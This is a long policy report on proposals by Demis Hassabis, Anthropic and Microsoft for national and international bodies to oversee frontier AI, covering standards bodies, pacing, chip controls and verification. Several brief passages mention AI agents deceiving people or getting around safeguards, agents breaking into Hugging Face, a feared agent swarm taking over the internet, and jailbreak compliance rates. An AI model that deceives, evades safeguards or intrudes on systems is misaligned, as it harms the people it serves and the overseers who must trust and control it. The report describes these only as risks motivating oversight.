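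Hassabis spoke about it again in London on 2 June, according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). He thought only "some form of international cooperation" would be meaningful, because so many countries were researching AI or hosting its data centres. Unfortunately, he added, such cooperation was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", a remark Aletihad also carried.

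He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change with the technology, according to Kumar's *AI Demands International Cooperation* (2025). A national regulator could provide that without a treaty. Hassabis did not draw that conclusion in London, but his 2026 essay largely depends on it.

### Davos, January 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so", he answered. The writer Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter, and New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduced it. Hassabis said it had always been his "dream" that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AGI) drew near. By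 AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being.

This is a smaller commitment than it sounds, because Chang's question had already assumed away the main obstacle. Hassabis agreed to a pause in which every large rival would also stop, including the Chinese ones, whose government would have to go along with it, but he did not offer to pause Google's work alone.

On 20 January he appeared with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in a discussion with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis still put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. He thought the technical problem of making it safe was "very tractable" if researchers had time and could work together, but much harder if separate projects raced one another. So he mainly wants international cooperation to give researchers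 more time.

He said countries vitally needed to agree on "minimum safety standards for deployment" because the technology would cross every border. He would also have liked a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast, but said that would take "some coordination that is hard". Such standards are closer to ICAO's work than to CERN's. Across the two Davos conversations, he dreamed of the joint laboratory, but his practical request was for minimum standards.

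Minton Beddoes was sceptical of both men. She said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". When Amodei asked why the industry couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline, she told him he could just do it, and he replied that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace. At the end, Hassabis agreed that a slower arrival would be better for the world, and Minton Beddoes said the two of them could do something about that.

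### The essay of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to test frontier AI. He expected AGI in "a few short years" and thought commercial and geopolitical competition was making the technology advance faster than anyone's understanding of it.

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, according to his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In June the administration had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any set procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted the new body to start work by the end of the year.

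Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA. AI companies would provide most of the money, enough to hire leading engineers and buy computing power for large-scale tests. Independent technical experts and people from the open-source community would sit on the board. He told Axios that independent members should hold the majority, and that he had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

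The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it released the model openly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Frontier Labs would be encouraged to publish technical details of their models, keep their systems secure, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Hassabis expected companies to welcome the label for its prestige.

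OpenAI's leaders had wanted inspectors to track computing power and energy. Unlike those measures, benchmarks would catch a dangerous model trained with little of either. But inspectors can run benchmarks only on a model that already exists, whereas they can count chips before training begins. A benchmark threshold therefore suits a body that checks products before release. It is less useful against a company that keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it to build the next one.

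Testing would be voluntary at first. Companies would share new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would check them for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology. It could also test whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security matters.

The companies would at first help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Outside auditors could also help.

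Hassabis asked companies to hand over their models "up to 30 days" before launch. This sets a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would meet the terms as written. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the request as "at least 30 days", which would be a minimum.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", companies would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis thought this requirement "could quickly follow", but he did not suggest a date or explain who would decide that the tests were good enough. Bengio told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, with independent auditors checking that companies had met the standards.

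Hassabis's most far-reaching proposal, made in a single clause, was that the body could tighten its rules if the dangers grew, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". FINRA disciplines individual firms and brokers, but it has no power to order an industry-wide slowdown. The proposed slowdown is the part of the essay closest to the yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI's leaders floated in 2023. Hassabis did not say who would order it or whether a company could refuse. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law, so government backing would matter a good deal.

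At the end of his framework, Hassabis said the American effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and would "ideally" lead other countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks and share the benefits. He proposed no international organisation and did not mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA. In 2023 he had proposed starting with international agreement and perhaps adding an auditor last. Under the new framework, an American testing body would fill the auditor's role and come first, and he hoped international agreement would follow.

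Some people who shared his worries did not want to proceed in that order. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) covered the essay alongside "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers that relies on international coordination to delay superintelligence.

Still, his change of order is defensible. He had been saying since early 2025 that countries were cooperating less. American companies make most of the strongest models, so a US body could address most of the problem without waiting for a treaty. Access to the American market would also give foreign developers a reason to comply. But once a US body is running, the US government has less need to accept an international one.

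### Praise from rivals

Within days, the essay won praise from people who rarely agree. Satya Nadella called the proposal "important", and Altman was among those who called it "thoughtful", according to Martin Peers of The Information. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had once worried about Google controlling very powerful AI, thought it was "a good starting point for discussions". Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent" in Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, also endorsed it.

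Kahn reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of anything like licensing, saw merit in the idea and thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. The essay was open enough that Sacks and Hassabis may have had different things in mind. Sacks liked that an industry body would keep regulators at a distance, while Hassabis wanted one that could eventually keep a model off the American market.

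Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) attributed some of the warm reception to Hassabis himself, who lives in London, has a Nobel Prize and has stayed out of most of Silicon Valley's feuds. Peers doubted that the compliments would achieve much. The compliments also committed nobody to anything, since a chief executive can praise a proposal without handing over a model.

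### Objections to FINRA as a model

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has complained that it serves the brokerage firms that fund it, and that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it applied the label to no firm, though SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved it. Unlike FINRA, which has legal powers and a federal supervisor, Hassabis's body would begin without the power to compel anyone.

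The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* questioned whether a body funded by AI companies could ever tell them to stop. A majority of independent board members would help, but probably not enough if the companies could withdraw their money or models.

*Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) quotes a technology executive who suggested the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better precedent. American nuclear operators set it up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and it sends industry experts to review one another's plants. The operators had a strong common interest in preventing another accident, which could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies arguably have a similar common interest, but a company that delays a model may lose customers to competitors within weeks, whereas a nuclear utility does not lose customers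 to the plant in the next state when it shuts down for repairs.

### Objections to American leadership

The only reason Hassabis gave foreign governments and companies to accept an American body's judgement was entry to the US market, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted. A month earlier, China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

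The market is a real incentive for some developers. Kahn compared the proposed body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries' drug regulators follow in practice. If the AI tests were strict enough, the American body might set the world's standard in the same way, without a treaty.

But a government that builds a powerful model for its own army or intelligence service doesn't need American customers, and Kahn pointed out that such a model could still threaten people everywhere. Openly released models are another gap, because the United States can stop a company from selling one to Americans but can hardly recall copies that people have already downloaded. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control might have dangerous capabilities. An American body would be weakest here, and an international one could do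 more only if it reached developers before they released their models.

The chief analyst of the consultancy Greyhound Research raised a different problem with the proposal. The EU was about to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, Britain had its own AI Security Institute, China was issuing licences, and California and New York had laws. Other governments would see a US-led body built around national security as one more national scheme. Its tests might also concentrate on what matters to intelligence agencies, at the expense of privacy and reliability. An independent security consultant thought a purely American standard would probably fail without recognition abroad, and would put US companies at a disadvantage.

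At the G7 summit in June, Hassabis and Amodei called for a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web. A coalition that excludes China can set standards for its members' companies, but it cannot bring about the worldwide slowdown that Hassabis said in January he would support.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's proposal made more progress in two months than the joint laboratory had in years. In July the Trump administration was considering a similar body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee as it does FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarised. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the idea. That same month the head of the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned after about three months.

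Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's essay, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

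By late September the three companies were planning to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted a federal supervisor, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had decided what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

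Without the government, the authority would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and federal supervision. A private group of AI companies can't make its tests a condition of selling in the United States, the requirement that would have given Hassabis's body its power. The group could still become the basis for a law, which Congress might pass sooner because the tests would already exist, but it could also give Congress an excuse not to pass one.

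According to 虎嗅网, the founders were still arguing in October over whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to independent organisations. Whoever runs the tests gets access to unreleased models and a large say in what counts as safe enough. If the authority runs them, the companies that fund it are in effect assessing themselves. Independent testers would need computing power, deep access to the models and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company they are examining.

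In his July essay, Hassabis proposed that the standards body develop the skill to write its own secret tests, with help from outside auditors. An authority that only set standards and certified auditors would be much smaller than the one he proposed. It might also be more independent, if the auditors were well paid and the companies could not choose among them.

### How far does Hassabis speak for Google?

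Hassabis runs Google's main AI laboratory under Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Axios described the July essay as a "personal manifesto". Hassabis published it on his own accounts and signed it with his job titles at Google DeepMind and its sister company for drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs. He made no promises on Google's behalf, not even to submit its next model for testing.

Pichai has sometimes used similar language. In April 2023, six months before Hassabis's *Guardian* interview, he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that making AI safe would take treaties among nations as well as domestic laws, but he did not propose a particular agency.

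Google's policy staff have mostly preferred to rely on existing regulators. In a June 2023 filing to the US Commerce Department, the company favoured having a central adviser, such as the government's standards institute NIST, guide the agencies responsible for each industry, and explicitly argued against a "Department of AI". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made much the same case in 2024, and in its 2025 filing to the White House the company asked for national rules to override state ones. This doesn't strictly contradict Hassabis, since a country could rely on its existing regulators and still join an international body. But while Hassabis has mostly talked about the international oversight that is missing, Google's lobbyists have mostly warned Washington against adding too much regulation.

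In 2023, Hassabis proposed starting with a scientific panel and leaving inspectors for later. The Google executive closest to that approach was James Manyika, a senior vice president who co-chaired a UN advisory body on AI in a personal capacity. The body's final report, in September 2024, took roughly the same position. It recommended an international scientific panel, and it considered an AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce but declined to recommend one at that stage.

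Google's part in the planned Standards Authority is the best evidence that the company has adopted something Hassabis proposed, but the authority covers only the American, industry-run part of his ideas. Google did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

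## Does Anthropic want a global AI body?

Anthropic signed the Paris Call but has proposed more limited global institutions than OpenAI or Hassabis have. In 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote a proposal for an international scientific panel with no power over companies. For the next two and a half years he and his colleagues mostly urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. In June 2026 Anthropic began to argue that the world needs a way to slow AI development by agreement, which would require China's participation. Amodei took up the idea in September and November. He wants governments to coordinate and outsiders to verify what companies do, but his plan does not include an international agency to run the arrangement.

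### 2023: chips, then a panel

Amodei testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman's hearing. He first recommended securing the AI supply chain, from chips and the machines that make them to the finished models, which a rival could steal. He also wanted new models to be required to pass safety tests, both during development and before release, and he asked for public money for the science of testing, which he considered immature. He compared near-future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed or operated. Jack Clark had spoken at the UN Security Council a week earlier, but the United States could carry out all three of Amodei's recommendations by itself.

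OpenAI's leaders had suggested tracking computing power so that international inspectors could find risky projects. Amodei wanted to control the chips that provide it so that some countries could not start such projects at all. Tracking would need China's cooperation, while Amodei's plan assumed China was a rival.

In October 2023, Amodei and six co-authors called for an international body inspired by the IPCC. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 27 October, the same week as Hassabis's *Guardian* interview. Two of the co-authors, Suleyman and Schmidt, had already been calling for such a panel. The other four came from policy research and diplomacy, among them Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal as the authors'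 own view.

The panel would report regularly on what AI could do, how fast it was improving, when it might reach particular milestones and what might reduce the risks. Suleyman and colleagues wanted experts from around the world to run it, drawing on companies, universities, governments and civil society. It would cover only safety and security, and would develop benchmarks that every country could recognise. It would need stable funding so that funders could not influence its conclusions. At first it would be "a purely fact-finding exercise", and it would avoid taking on any authority to regulate or make policy.

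The IPCC reviews published research, but much of the best evidence about frontier AI comes from tests that companies run on their own unreleased models. The panel would therefore have to persuade companies to share the results. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to respect intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing in detail. But because disclosure would be voluntary, a company that expected an unwelcome finding could send less, and the panel could not demand more.

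Governments would also have less control over the proposed panel than they have over the IPCC. Their line-by-line approval slows the IPCC down, but it makes the result hard for any government to disown. Suleyman and colleagues wanted to keep their panel away from politics, and they listed winning broad international support as one of the problems still to solve. An expert panel could write faster and more bluntly, but governments would find it easier to ignore. The International AI Safety Report has since taken on much of this work, also without regulatory powers.

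### The case for a lead over China

Amodei set out a larger plan in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do, for instance in medicine. He recommended an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that backed its strategy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would eventually do better by taking the deal than by competing.

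Amodei likened this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Eisenhower's speech also proposed the agency that became the IAEA. Countries got help with reactors, and in return they promised not to use it for weapons and let inspectors check. In Amodei's version, countries would get AI technology in return for siding with the coalition, and he did not describe any inspections.

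In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, Amodei argued that chip controls would largely decide whether the world had one AI superpower or two. The next month, he also put democratic leadership and the chip supply first in his statement on Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* page. Anthropic then asked for tighter chip controls in a March filing to the White House.

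Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, gave the bluntest version of the view of China behind these requests. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence" and wants control of the most critical technologies and supply chains. If he is right, a joint agency would be of little use, since Chinese leaders would follow its rules only under pressure. Chhabra also pointed out that since September 2025 Anthropic had refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region. He said no other frontier company did this.

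Amodei worried about AI companies as well as China. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quoted at length, he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and named AI companies as the next tier of risk.

Anthropic's *2028*, a company paper from May 2026, is the fullest statement of the argument. It contrasts a future in which the United States and its allies are far ahead in AI with one in which China is roughly level with them.

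1. Computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and the United States and its allies control the best chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.
2. Chinese companies stay close by getting around the controls. They smuggle chips, rent computing power in foreign data centres, which US export law does not cover, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
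3. If Washington closes these routes, the American lead could grow from several months to between 12 and 24 months by 2028.
4. A lead buys time for safety. In a close race, companies skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate.
5. A lead also buys bargaining power, which the United States could use to get Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

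Anthropic had some evidence for doubting Chinese companies' safety work. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

The first two steps are slightly in tension. If chips decide the race and Huawei makes so few, Chinese models should be years behind, but Anthropic itself put them only months behind. It attributes the small gap to the workarounds, and executives at Chinese laboratories do complain about a shortage of chips. But it's hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from smuggling and copying and how much from good research, and the promised lead of 12 to 24 months depends on the answer.

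The fifth step matters most for a global body, and the history of nuclear weapons counts against it. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection while the Americans kept their bombs, and it tested its own in 1949. The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came after both sides had arsenals. This is only one case, and AI chips differ from bombs, but it is the closest precedent for a country trying to set up an international inspection body while far ahead.

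### Does the argument feed the race?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China goes on. But he doubts that anyone has shown what leading in AI would mean: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

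China would probably react badly. A government that expects its rival to gain decisive military superiority within two years has a reason to race harder and steal more, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone. Publishing the plan may therefore provoke some of the behaviour it is meant to contain. Anthropic could reply that Beijing was already racing, having put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that some of its chip programmes began years before the export controls. That is true, and it means the controls didn't start the race, but they may still affect its speed.

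*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, mocks the idea of a short window because people have been saying AGI is two years away since at least 2017. The pace of AI progress in 2026 has made that objection much weaker. ChinAI has a stronger case against Anthropic's claim that a regime could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Armies have usually needed much longer because they must buy equipment, retrain people and change how they fight. If that is still true, a lead of a few months matters less to either side than Anthropic supposes, and a slowdown would be less dangerous.

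*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. Anthropic has an answer, since its paper describes Chinese hacking abroad and exports of surveillance technology to other autocrats, but neither comes close to the global domination that would justify treating a Chinese lead as intolerable.

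### June 2026: the option to slow down

Three weeks after the May paper, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which had a different emphasis and dealt with recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) dates it to 4 June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, the company's centre for studying AI's effects on society. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In a standard exercise, the company's best model made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

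Favaro and Clark thought an AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions were ready. They thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work on the most advanced models so that society and safety research could keep up.

Favaro and Clark attached strict conditions. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected that it would slow down if systems for verifying this existed and the other frontier developers verifiably slowed down. They thought one company stopping alone would be much less useful, because it would change who was in front without creating a wider process for deciding what to do.

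Fudan University researchers concluded that such an arrangement needs both the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* described it as an extremely complex form of arms control. The Fudan researchers also noted that the post coincided with Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A warning that a product may need arms control can also advertise the product, but it gives governments a reason to restrict the company, which investors rarely welcome.

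Favaro and Clark wrote in their post that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and "who adjudicates". They left all three questions open and promised research and meetings with policymakers, academics and rival companies. An adjudicator trusted by several countries would effectively be an international agency, so they came close to asking for one.

A verified slowdown need not lead to a global AI body, though. Their example of successful verification was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Each country sent its own inspectors to the other's bases, and no international agency took part. A slowdown could similarly rest on a deal between the United States and China, with American and Chinese inspectors and no role for other countries.

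### "Policy on the AI Exponential", 10 June 2026

Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding regulation in the United States. He said Anthropic had waited because in 2023 and 2024 it could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so a law written then might have imposed useless requirements and missed the real risks. The company therefore supported laws requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, as California and New York now do. His explanation omits his Senate testimony, in which he had already said that new models should have to pass tests, though he had also warned that the science was young.

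By June 2026 he thought the risks were plain to see. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed banks and governments. He now wanted a regulator like the FAA. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.

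This was entirely national, and tougher than the body Hassabis proposed a month later, which would start with voluntary tests. Amodei said stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". He didn't describe those measures, and he thought it unwise to get ahead of events.

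The IAEA exists to guard nuclear material, so a reader could take the remark as a promise to support something like it when the time comes. But Amodei expected that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. The IAEA was founded four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the treaty that obliges most states to accept its inspections came into force thirteen years after that. If governments wait until AI resembles plutonium before they start negotiating, they will be many years late by Amodei's own forecast. He wrote that policymakers should lay the foundations for a faster response, but the foundations he described were national rules and an alliance.

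The alliance was a more detailed version of the 2024 entente. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries, write compatible safety rules, spread the economic benefits, and help defend each other. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The alliance would begin with democracies and admit others that met its standards. Ideally, the whole world would join.

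Some readers saw this as a Cold War strategy, as in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The alliance would struggle to grow into a global body because its members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which China's government is unlikely to do. The IAEA has no such requirement. Its members include China, Russia and Iran, and an organisation that inspects dangerous technology needs to include countries that other members distrust.

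The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules for one group of countries will not contain it. The institute, a peace research centre in Tokyo, wants a UN General Assembly process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body would resemble the authority that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023. Amodei's defenders can fairly answer that a General Assembly process would take years and that a group of allies could start now. Ho and colleagues left this trade-off open in 2023.

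### September 2026: three steps

Over the summer, Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was now helping to build its successors, and progress had accelerated sharply. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to learn much from. Researchers could now learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong, he argued, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

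He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

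The evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan most useful to a future agency, which would need people who can go into a company, see how it trains its models and report what they find. Amodei called putting evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But they would come from private organisations, at first by the company's invitation, and the plan doesn't provide for sending them into Chinese laboratories.

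The plan also limits how much democracies should slow down before China agrees. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as writing that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have. If they are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on extra safety work before a Chinese project that has not slowed down overtakes them. Amodei treats export controls as part of the safety plan because a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown.

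In May Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", while Amodei wanted an extra year or two. The existing lead is too short for that, so either tighter controls must first extend it or China must slow down too. That makes the third step more important than its place at the end of the list suggests. If Chinese companies keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last somewhat longer.

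Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, published objections from three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while proposing to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

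A freelance policy adviser made a similar complaint in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), arguing that China was unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". Shultz thought the founder of a technology company should not be making foreign policy. He also described a CBS News interview in which Amodei called his own position on China "hawkish" and conceded only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Such a treaty is still the most specific international agreement Amodei has suggested is possible.

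The angry words on both sides seem to have mattered less than the critics feared. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. Both countries would have to sacrifice a great deal for a slowdown, though, and not much for a hotline.

### November 2026: a law, and the controls stay

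In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step more firmly on 30 November, saying the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Most of the essay outlines legislation. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thought this came close to a licence to train. Amodei now preferred to set the pace through a qualified agency that would hold back any model whose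 safeguards had not kept up with its abilities, rather than through a cap on computing power for research.

He also wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter period shows how long Anthropic thinks it can wait while its competitors are free to carry on.

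Amodei meant these principles for Congress, American states and other countries. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as insisting that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Similar laws in many countries would achieve some of what ICAO's standards achieve in aviation, but no one would audit whether each country enforced them.

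Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei endorsed and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Others think the United States should use the controls to bargain with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI to bring about a mutual slowdown. The missile treaty that Favaro and Clark cited supports his argument. NATO began putting new American missiles in Europe in 1983 while offering to negotiate, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. It came back in 1985, and two years later the two countries agreed to scrap their missiles of this type, including the new American ones. Amodei has not offered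 to trade the controls away. If the controls are permanent, it isn't clear what China would gain by slowing down.

### Is this support for an agency?

Amodei has supported a body that only assesses the science. He thanked two of his co-authors on that proposal, Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his June essay. Anthropic has not called for an inspectorate with powers over companies and states, which would go much further. In June, Altman and Pachocki asked for an international organisation but did not propose giving it power to inspect. Amodei has asked for evaluators inside companies and a government able to stop a training run, but not for an international organisation to direct them.

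Dario Amodei is reluctant to support a global AI body because of his view of China and his insistence that countries keep full authority over their own affairs, though he wants stronger regulation than most of his rivals do. An agency that could halt a Chinese training run could presumably halt an American one too, and it would have Chinese inspectors or Chinese votes. Anthropic would probably accept international checks if they reliably caught cheating, covered every developer near the frontier, and did not weaken the democracies' relative position. Even if Anthropic sets those conditions in good faith, they may never be met, especially while it asks Washington to widen the American lead, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

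A two-part arrangement would fit what Anthropic has written so far. Allied countries would recognise one another's testing agencies, with or without a small body like ICAO to audit them, and the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown under a separate treaty. Neither part requires a global agency. One would be needed if the two governments could not agree on whether somebody had cheated, and Anthropic has not yet answered Favaro and Clark's question about who adjudicates.

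## What kind of international body does Microsoft favour?

Microsoft wants governments to agree on common standards for AI and each enforce them on its own companies, much as they do with ICAO's aviation rules. It did not ask for an international inspectorate in either of its two main papers on the subject, from 2023 and 2024. Its boldest requests were for national laws, and by 2025 its president, Brad Smith, was mainly asking the US government to help American companies sell AI abroad.

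### The blueprint of May 2023

Smith presented a five-point plan in Washington on 25 May 2023, three days after OpenAI's leaders proposed their authority for superintelligence. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* covered the event, and the paper behind it, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), gave the details:

1. Build on government safety frameworks, starting with the one that the US standards institute NIST had finished that January.
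2. Require "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure.
3. Regulate AI layer by layer, from the finished application down to the data centre.
4. Publish more about AI systems, and give academics and non-profits access to them.
5. Set up partnerships between governments and companies to deal with the problems AI causes, such as faked videos.

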